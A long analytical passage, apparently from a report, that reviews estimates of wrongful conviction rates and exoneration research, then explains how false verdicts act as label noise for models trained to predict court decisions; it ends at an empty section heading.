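The law professor George Thomas replied to Cassell in the same journal with *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* (2018), which used claims sent to the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission. In its first ten years, the Commission closed 1,946 claims from a pool of about 160,000 imprisoned felons, and 10 people were exonerated. If those 10 were the only innocent prisoners, the wrongful conviction rate would be 0.006%. If every claimant was innocent and every innocent prisoner had made a claim, it would be 1.2%.

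Thomas thinks 1.2% is a safe ceiling because guilty claimants, who may win release and compensation, almost certainly outnumber innocent prisoners who never apply. This assumption is plausible but untested, and it is weakest for prisoners with short sentences, who may be released before the Commission finishes reviewing their claims. He gives a likely range of 0.125% to 0.5% for all felony convictions, about 4 to 16 times Cassell's estimate. Like Cassell, he thinks earlier estimates, including his own, were too high. He also agrees that disputes over intent or self-defence shouldn't count, since he regards the jury's answer as the accepted truth.

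Cassell also makes the moral point that many wrongly convicted people had earlier convictions. Of 1,536 exonerees with known histories, 42% had a felony record. This is close to the share among people charged with felonies, which was 43% in a government survey he cites. He also quotes Findley (2018), who wrote that people with a record have an exoneration rate almost 50% higher than people without one. The two comparisons conflict on whether a record raises the risk of false conviction, and neither can separate that risk from the chance of later being cleared.

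James Doyle, a critic quoted in San Quentin News' *Utah Professor Claims Wrongful Convictions Are Minimal in Our Society*, objects that Cassell seems to discount errors that affect blameworthy people. Doyle thinks that an exact rate may be impossible to determine, but that researchers do know something about how errors are distributed, especially by race.

### Innocent people who plead guilty

The third step is the weakest part of Cassell's estimate because it assumes that known exonerations have the same mix of pleas and trials as all false convictions. The mix among known exonerations has changed quickly. Guilty pleas made up 4.5% of about 200 DNA exonerations in a 2008 study by Brandon Garrett. They made up about 7.5% of the registry's cases in 2010, 15% in 2015 and 17% in 2016. Innocent defendants can't have become four times as willing to plead guilty in eight years, especially since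 most of these convictions were much older than that.

In 133 Houston exonerations, the defendants had pleaded guilty to drug charges before the laboratory tested the substances, and the tests later found no illegal drugs. Cassell argues, based on a remark by the county's public defender, that most of these defendants had tried to buy real drugs and been cheated, which would make them guilty of a different crime, attempted purchase. Even so, the verdict was false if it was for possession. A county that stops testing once a defendant pleads guilty would have no such exonerations, however many innocent people had pleaded guilty.

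If pleas make up 95% of convictions but 17% of exonerations, then the exoneration rate is about 90 times as high for trial convictions as for plea convictions. Part of the gap arises because murder accounts for many exonerations and defendants charged with murder go to trial more often. The rest could arise because pleas are more accurate than trial verdicts, or because plea convictions are reexamined less often.

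There is some evidence that innocent people are less likely than guilty people to accept plea deals, which would make convictions by plea more accurate. Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins accused psychology students of cheating and offered to let them confess and avoid a more serious proceeding. Of the guilty students, 89.2% took the deal, compared with 56.4% of the innocent ones. Legal scholars call innocent people's greater tendency to refuse such deals the innocence effect.

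Suppose the 1,000 invented defendants from the first section, 900 guilty and 100 innocent, accept plea deals at the same rates as the students. Then 803 guilty and 56 innocent people plead guilty, so 6.6% of the pleas are false. If trials convict 30% of the remaining innocent defendants and 95% of the remaining guilty ones, 12.4% of those convictions are false. The error rate for pleas is about half the rate for trials, yet pleas produce about four-fifths of all the false convictions. By Cassell's figures, the error rate for trials is about 76 times the rate for pleas. The example can't supply the true ratio, because students who risk trouble with their teachers are a poor model for people who risk decades in prison. It does show that there can be a real innocence effect and still be far more false pleas than Cassell allows.

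False guilty pleas are hard to discover, partly because they often bring short sentences. They also leave no trial record in which a lawyer could find a lying witness or a faulty test. A defendant who pleads guilty usually swears in court that he did it, so he must later persuade a judge that he lied under oath then and is telling the truth now. Some defendants avoid swearing to guilt by entering an Alford plea, which lets them accept conviction while maintaining their innocence.

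Robert Wilcoxson pleaded guilty to a drug-related murder in North Carolina, but he got his case reopened, and the state's Innocence Inquiry Commission found him innocent. Cassell, an expert witness for the officers Wilcoxson later sued, uses the case to argue that innocent defendants who plead guilty commit perjury and share some blame. Zalman and Norris criticise research on error rates for ignoring false pleas and minor offences or making unsupported assumptions about them. Their criticism applies to Cassell and to Allen and Laudan, whose overall estimates depend heavily on how they treat pleas.

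### The estimates side by side

| Source | Population | Method | False conviction rate | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia, from Marquis | US felony convictions, 1989–2003 | Exonerations, raised about twelvefold, over convictions | 0.027% | Far too low |
| Cassell | US violent crime convictions | Trial error rate, scaled down, plus pleas | 0.016–0.062% | Too low |
| Thomas | North Carolina felony convictions | Claims of innocence | 0.125–0.5% | Too low if many innocent people never claim |
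| Allen and Laudan | All US convictions | Trial error rate plus pleas | 0.84% | Too high for trials, too low for pleas |
| Surveys of officials | Not defined | Opinion | 0.5–3% | Unknown |
| Risinger | Capital rape-murders, 1982–1989 | DNA exonerations | 3.3–5% | 3.3% is probably a minimum |
| Gross and colleagues | Death sentences, 1973–2004 | Survival analysis | 4.1% | Probably too low |
| Loeffler and colleagues | Men entering Pennsylvania prisons, 2015–2016 | Anonymous survey | 6.2% | Probably too high |
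| RAND surveys | State prisoners, around 1980 | Survey | 6–15% | Too high |
| Walsh and colleagues | Virginia sexual assaults, 1973–1987 | DNA retesting | 11.6–12.6% | Too high for convictions of the wrong person |

Only the Pennsylvania survey covers a broad, well-defined group of ordinary prisoners, including those who will never be exonerated. Part of the gap between its 6.2% figure and the low estimates exists because the survey includes disputes over consent that Cassell and Thomas leave out. Most of the rest depends on how many of the men were lying. If the true rate were 0.5%, about 94% of the men who claimed complete innocence would have been wrong about their own case or lying on an anonymous form that couldn't help them. That is possible, because people also lie to protect their self-respect. For felonies that lead to prison, a rate anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to about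 6% fits the evidence, and there is no good reason to trust an estimate as low as Scalia's.

### Wrongful acquittals

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2007), the statistician Bruce Spencer estimated how often juries convict innocent defendants and how often they acquit guilty ones. He used a study in which judges, before learning the jury's verdict, recorded the one they would have given. Whenever judge and jury disagree, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in a quarter of cases, their average accuracy can't be above 87.5%, and the jury's can't be either unless juries are more accurate than judges. Spencer estimated that juries were right in at most 87% of the cases. With stronger assumptions, he put the chance of conviction for an innocent defendant at 25%, the chance of acquittal for a guilty one at 14%, and the false conviction rate at 10%. He warned that the cases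 were not a representative sample, and they include no guilty pleas. A judge who would have acquitted may also have thought the defendant probably did it but that the proof fell short, so some of these errors may be about whether guilt was proved rather than whether the defendant committed the crime.

Spencer's three rates together imply that roughly a third of the acquitted defendants were guilty. Cassell argues instead that an acquitted defendant is far more likely to be guilty than innocent, because before trial a court has found probable cause and a prosecutor has judged the evidence strong enough to convict. Nobody has tested either view on a set of acquittals where the truth is known.

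Allen and Laudan argue that reformers should count false acquittals too. A rule that makes conviction harder protects some innocent defendants, but it also frees guilty ones, and some of them go on to attack other people. A legal system that looked only at false convictions could reduce them to zero by convicting nobody. Allen and Laudan are right in principle, but the size of the harm depends on how many acquitted people are guilty and how often they reoffend. Cassell calculates that an American is about 30,000 times as likely to become a victim of violent crime as to go to prison through a false conviction. This ratio doesn't measure the harm from false acquittals, because most violent crime has nothing to do with them, and the police never arrest anyone for much of it. The ratio also depends on Cassell's very low estimate of the false conviction rate.

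Researchers can correct a few false "guilty" labels from exoneration records, but they have no registry of wrongful acquittals or comparable source for correcting false "not guilty" labels. An acquitted person has no reason to reopen the case, and new proof of guilt rarely leads to another trial, though it did for Timothy Hennis.

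## Court records of people who were later cleared

Exonerations give researchers a set of verdicts that were probably false, often with the court records still intact. Researchers can use those records to check whether a careful reader, or a model given the text, could have noticed the mistake at the time. That depends on what went wrong. A reader can find an expert witness's bad arithmetic in the transcript, but not a police document that the defence never received.

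### What went wrong in known cases

The National Registry of Exonerations records which factors contributed to each conviction. The table gives the Registry's figures for the 147 exonerations first reported for 2024 and roughly sorts the factors by what a trial record would and wouldn't contain.

| Factor | Cases | Share | Usually in the record | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 106 | 72% | The testimony | Proof that the witness lied |
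| Official misconduct | 104 | 71% | Little or nothing | The withheld evidence or the pressure on witnesses |
| Inadequate legal defence | 48 | 33% | What the lawyer did in court | What the lawyer could have found |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 | 29% | The expert's testimony, with some of the mistakes | Laboratory notes and later research |
| Mistaken identification | 38 | 26% | The identification, sometimes with the police procedure | The real culprit |
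| False confession | 22 | 15% | The confession | Much of what happened during questioning |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the average case had about 2.4 of these factors. Each share is also a minimum, because registry staff record only the factors they know about.

Misconduct is the hardest factor for a reader to detect. In 95 of the 147 cases (65%), officials failed to disclose evidence pointing to innocence to the defence. Witness tampering occurred in 43 cases and perjury by an official in 39. Only eight cases involved dishonesty by a prosecutor in court, which a transcript might reveal.

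The pattern for 2025 looks similar. The registry found misconduct in 70 of 97 exonerations (72%), 55 of them with undisclosed evidence, according to figures reproduced in Levy's *National Registry* (2026). Misleading forensic evidence rose to 40%, according to The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026), but that is only about 11 more cases.

These percentages describe only false convictions that were overturned. Withheld evidence can be a legal ground for a new trial, but an honest witness's mistake usually isn't, so misconduct is probably more common among exonerations than among all false convictions.

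A Virginia court convicted Gilbert Merritt in 2001 of a murder at a convenience store. No eyewitness placed him there and no physical evidence connected him to the crime, but an acquaintance testified that he had confessed to her. She later recanted and said that a detective, Glenn Ford, had coerced her. A court convicted Ford of perjury and other charges in 2010. Someone reading the trial record in 2001 could have seen that the case depended on her word, but not that the police had coerced her.

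The evidence in the burglary case against Sherman Townsend in Minneapolis was just as weak. The people in the house couldn't identify the intruder, but a man from the neighbourhood told police he was certain he had seen Townsend running away. Townsend later met this man in prison, where the man admitted he was the burglar.

Weak evidence is a reason to suspect a wrongful conviction, but many guilty people are also convicted on the word of one witness. A wrongful conviction can look well supported. Sandra Hemme had confessed to murder and pleaded guilty, so her file would have given a reader little reason to doubt her guilt. The prosecution had not disclosed evidence in her favour, and her lawyer had not investigated the history of mental illness that could have shown her confession was false.

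### Appeals by people whom DNA later cleared

Appeal judges work mainly from the trial record, so they are the closest the legal system has to careful readers of old files. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) studied how they had treated the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. For 133 of them, Garrett found written decisions that gave reasons.

Before the DNA results, courts had overturned the convictions of 14% of these 133 people (18 or 19). Excluding death penalty cases, which courts reverse far more often, the rate was 9% among the remaining 121 people.

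To judge whether 9% was high, Garrett paired each of the 121 with a randomly chosen case from the same state and year that had a conviction for the same crime but no DNA test. Courts had overturned 10% of the matched convictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Judges were therefore no more likely to order a new trial for people now known to be innocent than for defendants in ordinary rape and murder cases.

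This is strong evidence that the appeal process did not pick out innocent people, but it slightly understates how well judges can do so. An innocent prisoner who won an appeal and went free never needed a DNA test, so Garrett's group leaves out many successful appeals by innocent people. Nobody knows how many of the 121 people in the comparison group were innocent, and that group included more cases in which the victim knew the accused, where the dispute was usually about consent.

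One pair of matched cases shows how hard it can be to tell from the files which defendant was later cleared. Ronnie Bullock was convicted in 1984 of raping a nine-year-old girl in Chicago. She and another girl had picked him out of line-ups, and the appeal court rejected his complaint that the identification was suggestive. DNA cleared him ten years later. His case was paired with that of Daniel Holland, whom a victim and her boyfriend had identified. Holland had also confessed, on a day when he suffered two broken ribs in a violent confrontation with police. An appeal court threw out his conviction, but higher courts restored it. A court refused his request for a DNA test, and he died in prison. Judging from the files, Holland's conviction looks more doubtful than Bullock's, but nobody has shown that Holland was innocent.

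Most of the 133 people challenged at least some of the evidence that had convicted them, but they rarely won:

| Evidence at trial | People convicted with it | Challenged it on any ground | Won on that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness identification | 104 | 47 | 4 |
| Forensic evidence | 77 | 25 | 6 |
| Informant testimony | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| Confession | 20 | 13 | 0 |

Forty-five people (34%) challenged none of this evidence. Garrett points out that few constitutional rules let a prisoner argue just that the evidence was wrong, and that many prisoners had neither new facts nor a good lawyer. Only Verneal Jimerson successfully challenged informant testimony, after it emerged that police had concealed what they offered the witness.

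The law on eyewitnesses made the problem worse. *Manson v. Brathwaite*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision, allows a court to admit an identification that police influenced if it seems reliable in other ways, such as the witness's certainty. But a hint from the police can itself make a witness certain. Twenty-nine of the cleared people Garrett studied had argued that police steered the witness, and all of them lost.

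Courts also relied on the harmless error doctrine, which lets a conviction stand if a mistake at trial would not have changed the verdict. Garrett found that in many of these cases judges rejected a claim because they thought the evidence of guilt outweighed the error, and some called that evidence "overwhelming." A model that processed those judgments would encounter statements by courts that an innocent person was clearly guilty.

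Court decisions also omit details that bear on reliability. Studies show that witnesses make more mistakes when they identify someone of another race. The Innocence Project reported such identifications in 48% of the DNA cases with eyewitness evidence. Garrett could find them in only 20% from the court decisions, because few decisions mentioned the witness's race.

Garrett wanted to compare people whom DNA cleared with people whose guilt it confirmed, which would directly test whether their files look different. He found only 63 confirmed cases, 36 of them with written decisions. Fifteen of those 36 were death penalty cases, often last attempts to stop an execution, so he judged the group too small and unusual for the comparison. He could still compare the type of evidence in the ordinary matched cases. Among the 85 that described it, 76% involved eyewitnesses and 19% confessions, close to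 the 78% and 15% among people later cleared. The type of evidence in a file therefore does little to show whether the verdict was false.

### Mistakes visible in the transcript

Forensic testimony is the main exception, because a reader with the right training can check an expert's reasoning against the science. Forensic evidence supported 113 of the 200 convictions. When he published, Garrett had read the transcripts of 61 of those trials, and in 35 (57%) the prosecution's expert gave testimony that was improper by the standards of the time. Another 12 cases involved misconduct that did not appear in the testimony.

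Such a mistake can be visible in blood evidence. Suppose a swab from a rape victim with type A blood shows only type A. The markers could all be hers, so the test may provide no information about the rapist. Analysts call this masking. An expert who ignores it and says that the rapist belongs to the roughly 40% of people with type A makes a weak case look stronger. Garrett found improper testimony in 22 of 41 transcripts with blood evidence, and most of these errors involved masking. Anyone who knew about masking and the victim's blood type could have caught them.

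At Jimmy Ray Bromgard's rape trial in Montana, the expert Arnold Melnikoff claimed that two people had a one in 100 chance of having head hair that looked the same under a microscope, and the same chance for pubic hair. He multiplied these to get one in 10,000. Nobody had measured either probability, and multiplying them is valid only if the two kinds of hair vary independently. The calculation appears in the Montana Supreme Court's 1993 decision, so a reader could have spotted the error without the transcript.

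At Gilbert Alejandro's trial, an analyst testified to a DNA match although the only test he had done was inconclusive. That testimony might have looked sound in the court record.

Defence lawyers could rarely expose such mistakes at trial. In his early reading of the transcripts, Garrett found only two trials in which the defence had its own forensic expert. He later gathered more than 200 transcripts for a book on 250 DNA exonerees, according to the University of Virginia's *U.Va. Law Professor Brandon Garrett's Book Examines Wrongful Conviction*.

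### Innocent defendants who were not convicted

A list of what went wrong in false convictions doesn't show which factors caused them. Even if 79% of people cleared by DNA evidence had been misidentified, misidentification may be just as common among innocent people who are charged and then released.

*Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a comparison group. The study used 460 cases from 1980 to 2012 in which a state indicted an innocent person for a violent felony. Courts convicted 260 of these people, who were later exonerated. The other 200 cases were "near misses", in which prosecutors or judges dismissed the case (182) or a jury acquitted the defendant (18). Every case needed evidence of innocence that would convince a reasonable person, and an official or juror who acknowledged that innocence. This excluded people cleared only on legal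 grounds.

Researchers coded the cases on more than 600 variables and rated the strength of each side's evidence. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together change the probability of an outcome. Ten factors separated the groups. For each one, the table gives the change in the probability that an innocent defendant in the study was convicted, with the other factors held at their averages. The last column is a judgment about what someone could have known at the time of the verdict.

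| Factor | Change, in percentage points | Knowable at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant aged 76 rather than 14 | −65 | Yes |
| State with the most executions per murder rather than the fewest | +27 | Yes |
| Strong prosecution case | −25 | Partly |
| Strong defence case | −24 | Mostly |
| Witness deliberately named the wrong person | −20 | Rarely |
| Prosecution withheld evidence | +19 | No |
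| Defendant had a criminal record | +19 | Yes |
| Someone other than an eyewitness lied | +16 | Rarely |
| Error in forensic evidence | +14 | Sometimes |
| Relative gave evidence for the defence | +13 | Yes |

Several familiar factors did not distinguish the false convictions from the near misses. Eyewitnesses were wrong in 83% of the false convictions and 75% of the near misses, a difference that could be due to chance. False confessions were more common in the near misses (22%) than in the false convictions (14%), but that difference disappeared once the team allowed for the type of crime and the date. Gould and colleagues conclude that these errors help to get innocent people indicted but don't determine whether they are convicted.

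Surprisingly, weak prosecution cases led to conviction more often than strong ones. A panel of 12 criminal justice professionals that reviewed 39 of the cases suggested that prosecutors who are sure of a defendant's guilt support weak evidence with unreliable witnesses and overlook evidence that favors the defendant. Selection could also explain the pattern. If lawyers prefer to reopen weak cases, innocent people convicted on strong evidence are less likely to be exonerated and therefore to be in the study.

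Another difference, which has little to do with error, is that most of the near misses never reached trial, while about 92% of the false convictions did. A relative can testify only if there is a trial, and the team found that forensic errors usually arose in testimony or interpretation rather than in the laboratory. The regression results may therefore partly reflect whether a case went to trial. Gould and colleagues acknowledge the limits of comparing trial testimony with statements from cases that never reached trial.

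### How well the factors predicted conviction

Gould and colleagues report that their model could accurately predict a false conviction versus a near miss nearly 91% of the time. This figure is the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve, 0.908, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen false conviction higher than a randomly chosen near miss. The share of cases the model classifies correctly depends on the cut-off and could be lower. On cases the model had not been fitted to, the area under the curve fell only to 87%.

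Much of this accuracy may come from how the cases were found. Simpler models, each with one group of factors plus controls for murder, Illinois and the period after DNA testing began, all scored between 0.80 and 0.83. Their similar scores, despite such different factors, suggest that the shared controls contributed a lot. Illinois, for example, had unusually many known false convictions, partly because journalists and innocence projects had looked for them.

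Every defendant in the study was innocent, so the model estimates the chance that an innocent person with certain features will be convicted. The team expected that it could also identify future cases likely to be false convictions, but checking verdict labels requires the chance that a convicted person with those features is innocent, which also depends on how many guilty people share them.

In the first section's example, 10% of defendants were innocent, courts convicted 30% of them and 95% of the guilty ones, and 3.4% of convictions were false. Suppose that a criminal record raises an innocent person's chance of conviction by 19 points, to 49%. If 10% of defendants with records are innocent, 5.4% of their convictions are false. If only 5% are innocent, the rate is 2.6%, lower than for defendants without records. A factor that makes an innocent person more likely to be convicted can therefore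 go with a lower rate of false convictions, and the study can't show whether criminal records do.

### Subramanyam Vedam's two trials

Juries in central Pennsylvania convicted Subramanyam Vedam in 1983 and again in 1988 of murdering a friend, whose body had been found in 1981 near the town of State College. He was exonerated on 2 October 2025.

According to the registry's summary, reproduced by The Charles Smith Blog, two parts of the prosecution's evidence were later discredited, a key witness's testimony and the state forensic witness's analysis of the bullet wounds. The registry also coded the case for perjury or false accusation and for official misconduct. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much either verdict depended on the testimony and how much on the wound analysis.

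An independent expert with the wound measurements might have caught the forensic mistakes. Rereading the testimony would not have revealed the evidence against the witness, which the convicted man's lawyers had to find outside the file.

A reader would also have seen that a second jury convicted Vedam. With the same invented rates, two juries that erred independently would both convict an innocent defendant 9% of the time, and only about 1.1% of double convictions would be false. But if both juries heard the same flawed evidence, the second verdict might add almost no information, and the share of false convictions would stay close to 3.4%. A dataset that included both trials would contain two wrong guilty labels for Vedam.

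## What a model that matched every conviction would have learned

Researchers train models for legal judgment prediction to fit past verdicts as closely as possible. Suppose 100 cases in the training data have almost the same description, and courts convicted the defendant in 88 of them. The output that fits those cases best is an 88% chance of conviction. The data don't show how many of the 88 committed the crime. Anyone who reads the 88% as the probability that a new defendant is guilty assumes that courts wrongly convict exactly as many defendants in such cases as they wrongly acquit.

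### The probability of conviction and the probability of guilt

Let *x* be the text that describes a case, *c*(*x*) the probability that a court convicts a defendant whose case has that text, and *g*(*x*) the probability that the defendant committed the crime. Two error rates relate *c*(*x*) to *g*(*x*). For cases with text *x*, *f*(*x*) is the probability that a court convicts an innocent defendant, and *m*(*x*) is the probability that it acquits a guilty one.

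A convicted defendant is either guilty or innocent. The chance that a defendant is guilty and convicted is *g*(*x*)(1 − *m*(*x*)), and the chance that a defendant is innocent and convicted is (1 − *g*(*x*))*f*(*x*). Adding them gives

*c*(*x*) = (1 − *m*(*x*))*g*(*x*) + *f*(*x*)(1 − *g*(*x*)).

Solving for the probability of guilt gives

*g*(*x*) = (*c*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)) / (1 − *m*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)).

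Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that this relation holds for any yes-or-no labels whose error rates vary from case to case. In the first section's example, courts convicted 30% of innocent defendants and acquitted 5% of guilty ones. If those rates applied to every text, the two probabilities would compare as follows:

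| Probability of guilt | Probability of conviction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 31% | 50% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

A perfect model of these courts would give a certainly innocent defendant a 30% chance of conviction. If its users called everyone with a predicted chance of conviction above 50% guilty, they would include people whose probability of guilt was only 31%.

Converting a predicted chance of conviction into a chance of guilt requires knowing how often courts convict innocent defendants and how often they acquit guilty ones, and nobody has measured these rates for real courts. Suppose courts convict 30% of innocent defendants and acquit 5% of guilty ones. A user who thought the first rate was 20% would convert a 62.5% chance of conviction into a 57% chance of guilt, when the right answer is 50%.

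The formula also breaks down if the two error rates add up to 1. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that they must stay below 1 because the label must carry information about the truth for each kind of case, not merely agree with it on average. Verdicts may not meet this requirement. Suppose the jury heard only one stranger's confident identification and no alibi, and the text records all of it. Suppose also that juries convict in 80% of such cases. Jurors hear the same evidence whether or not the defendant is guilty, so they convict 80% of the innocent and 80% of the guilty. This makes *f* 0.8 and *m* 0.2. The probability of conviction is then 80% whatever the probability of guilt, and the formula for guilt gives zero divided by zero.

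Courts still do much better than chance overall, because guilty defendants usually face stronger evidence. But a model that predicted verdicts perfectly from complete records would have learned how juries respond to evidence, so its outputs would track guilt only as far as juries weigh evidence correctly. Real texts leave out some of what jurors notice, such as how a witness behaves, so a verdict may carry slightly more information about guilt than the text does, if jurors judge such things well.

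### The score on 7,482 death sentences

Gross and colleagues studied 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US and used survival analysis to estimate that 4.1% of them, or about 307, were innocent. If a researcher used these verdicts as an answer key, every answer would be "guilty" and about 307 would be wrong.

| Model | Agrees with the verdict | Agrees with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces every verdict | 7,482 (100%) | 7,175 (95.9%) |
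| Answers "guilty" without reading the case | 7,482 (100%) | 7,175 (95.9%) |
| Identifies all 307 innocent people and no others | 7,175 (95.9%) | 7,482 (100%) |
| Calls 307 guilty people innocent and everyone else guilty | 7,175 (95.9%) | 6,868 (91.8%) |

A model that reproduces every verdict gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about all 307 innocent people. A model that always answers "guilty" gets the same score, because the dataset contains only convictions. A model that identifies every innocent person scores 4.1 points lower, the same score as a model that labels 307 guilty people innocent and all the innocent people guilty.

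These figures are uncertain because the estimate is. Its 95% interval of 2.8% to 5.2% corresponds to about 209 to 389 wrong labels. A model's accuracy against the truth can differ from its accuracy against the labels by as much as the share of labels that are wrong. If 4.1% are wrong, a model that leads another by less than about 8 points on the labels may not be better at identifying guilt.

The model's predictions could also be scored against each defendant's later legal status. By the end of 2004, 117 of the 7,482 defendants had been exonerated, so a model that reproduced every trial verdict would score 98.4%. Gross and colleagues point out that the exoneration rate matters in its own right because it directly measures how often courts impose death sentences on people whom the law later treats as not guilty.

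Adding acquittals makes it harder to score well by always answering "guilty", but it also adds wrong labels. Among the 1,000 invented defendants in the first section, a model that matched every verdict would be wrong about 75. A model that was right about all 1,000 would score 92.5% against the verdicts. Its measured false guilty rate would be 39%, because 45 of the 115 people labelled not guilty had committed the crime. Someone who knew only the labels would mistake this for a strong bias towards guilt.

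### Random, class-conditional and instance-dependent errors

Whether a model copies the courts' mistakes depends on how they are distributed. Researchers distinguish three types of label noise, which Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define by what the chance of a wrong label depends on:

| Type of noise | The chance of a wrong label depends on | Invented courtroom example |
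|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, or random | Nothing | A clerk enters 2% of all verdicts the wrong way round |
| Class-conditional | The true answer | Courts convict 30% of innocent defendants and acquit 5% of guilty ones, whatever the evidence |
| Instance-dependent | The true answer and the details of the case | Courts convict most innocent defendants whom a confident eyewitness has identified, and few others |

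Class-conditional noise shifts a model's probabilities but keeps them in the right order. In the table of guilt and conviction probabilities, a defendant who is more likely to be guilty is always more likely to be convicted. A researcher who knew the two error rates could therefore correct the model by moving its cut-off.

Instance-dependent noise can reverse the ranking of defendants by probability of guilt. Suppose courts convict 95% of guilty defendants with or without a confident eyewitness, but convict 80% of innocent defendants when there is one and 10% when there isn't. A man with a 40% probability of guilt who is identified by a confident eyewitness then has an 86% chance of conviction. Another man, with a 70% probability of guilt and no eyewitness against him, has a chance of about 70%. A model that estimated the probability of conviction perfectly would rank the first man above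 the second, even though he is less likely to be guilty.

Menon and colleagues show that instance-dependent noise doesn't change the best possible rule for deciding which answer is more likely if, in each case, the chance of a wrong label is below one half and the same whichever answer is true. Courts probably don't meet this condition, since criminal trials are supposed to acquit some guilty people to protect innocent ones.

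Even if courts met that condition, the result applies only to a cut-off of 50%, and a criminal conviction requires far more certainty. Suppose a user wants to call someone guilty only if the probability of guilt is above 95%. If courts convict 10% of the innocent and acquit 10% of the guilty in such cases, the matching cut-off for the probability of conviction is 86%. If both error rates are 2%, it is about 93%. The user would need to know the error rates for each kind of case to choose the right cut-off.

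### Why patterned errors survive training

In 100 of 200 hypothetical burglary trials, the only evidence is one confident eyewitness, and 60 of these defendants are innocent. In the other 100, police found the stolen goods in the defendant's home, and 5 defendants are innocent. A simple model gives each case the more common label for its kind of evidence. The table compares two sets of labels, each with 40 errors. In the first, every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the table shows expected numbers. In the second, all 40 errors are convictions of innocent people in the eyewitness cases.

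| Evidence | Truth | Labels with random errors | Labels with patterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident eyewitness | 40 guilty, 60 innocent | 44 guilty, 56 not guilty | 80 guilty, 20 not guilty |
| Stolen goods | 95 guilty, 5 innocent | 77 guilty, 23 not guilty | 95 guilty, 5 not guilty |

With random errors, "not guilty" is still the more common label in the eyewitness cases. The model predicts "not guilty" for these cases and "guilty" for the stolen-goods cases, and is wrong about 45 of the 200 defendants. No rule based only on the kind of evidence could do better. Random errors could reverse the 56–44 majority in a sample this small, but with 10,000 eyewitness cases they almost never would.

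With patterned errors, the model answers "guilty" for everyone and is wrong about 65 defendants. It has learned to predict guilt from confident eyewitness testimony because the courts trusted that testimony. Collecting more verdicts from the same courts wouldn't help, since about 80% of the new eyewitness cases would also be labeled guilty.

The model's answer changes in the example only because the error rate is extreme. If false convictions are a few percent of all convictions, most kinds of case will still have far more true guilty labels than false ones. The more common harm would then be overconfidence. In the first section's example, 24 of 100 convictions that rested on a single eyewitness were false, and a model trained on those labels would be almost certain of guilt when the true probability was 76%.

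It is also uncertain which features of a case are linked to real errors. Eyewitness evidence, for instance, was about as common in the ordinary convictions Garrett matched to DNA exonerations as in the exonerations themselves. The evidence for a pattern by race is stronger, at least for older rape convictions, although differences in how often errors are detected could explain part of the racial gap in exonerations.

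### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can test these ideas by changing some of the labels in a dataset with known answers and measuring how well a model trained on the altered labels predicts the original ones. Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and the network still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. Among those 101 labels, a digit's correct label would appear about 11 times and each wrong one about 10 times, and that small lead is enough if the dataset is large.

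When there are more classes, uniform noise spreads the wrong labels more thinly among them. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the best possible classifier withstands uniform noise until (*c* − 1)/*c* of the labels are wrong, where *c* is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, such as guilty and innocent.

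Concentrated errors do much more damage. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the MNIST labels at random, and the network still reached almost 100% accuracy. When they changed the same share by relabeling whole groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. They found that a network's answer tends to be the most common label among similar training examples, as in the burglary model. Their example is an annotator who sorts pictures of cats and dogs and labels every poodle a cat. A network trained on those labels would get poodles wrong but could be right about every other dog.

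Oyen and colleagues found that a small network trained on artificial data lost accuracy when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels did the most harm on examples that were easy to classify, far from the boundary between classes. Courts probably convict few people whose files plainly show innocence, so this worst case may overstate the harm from false convictions. A 20% error rate is also far above most estimates of the false conviction rate.

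In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, a 2021 study of human image labels, networks memorised wrong human labels more easily than the same share of synthetic ones, because people tend to mislabel misleading images. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) explains why this matters for training. With class-conditional noise, networks usually learn general patterns before they fit the wrong labels, so stopping training early helps. With instance-dependent noise on MNIST, test accuracy began to fall very early in training, so stopping early would help much less.

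Recent work with text models supports this. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reviews tests of finding names in text, where real errors by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to overcome than simulated errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on number problems coped with random answers in up to 80% of the training data. Models trained on their own earlier answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy, because their own mistakes were biased.

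Repeated labelling doesn't remove patterned errors either. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports an experiment that generated wrong labels ten times. Class-dependent errors fell evenly across the examples in a class, while instance-dependent errors repeatedly fell on the same examples. Subramanyam Vedam's two murder convictions may be an example of such a repeated error.

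Islam and colleagues created label errors with a known cause. They degraded images and data records in controlled ways, such as by lowering the contrast of a photograph of a dog until it looked like a cat, and had a group of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, sometimes failed on this noise, although they worked on similar amounts of noise from unreliable labellers. The experiment is a reasonable model of a witness who saw a robber in bad light, because in both cases the poor evidence itself suggests the wrong answer.

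### Mistakes that a model may not copy

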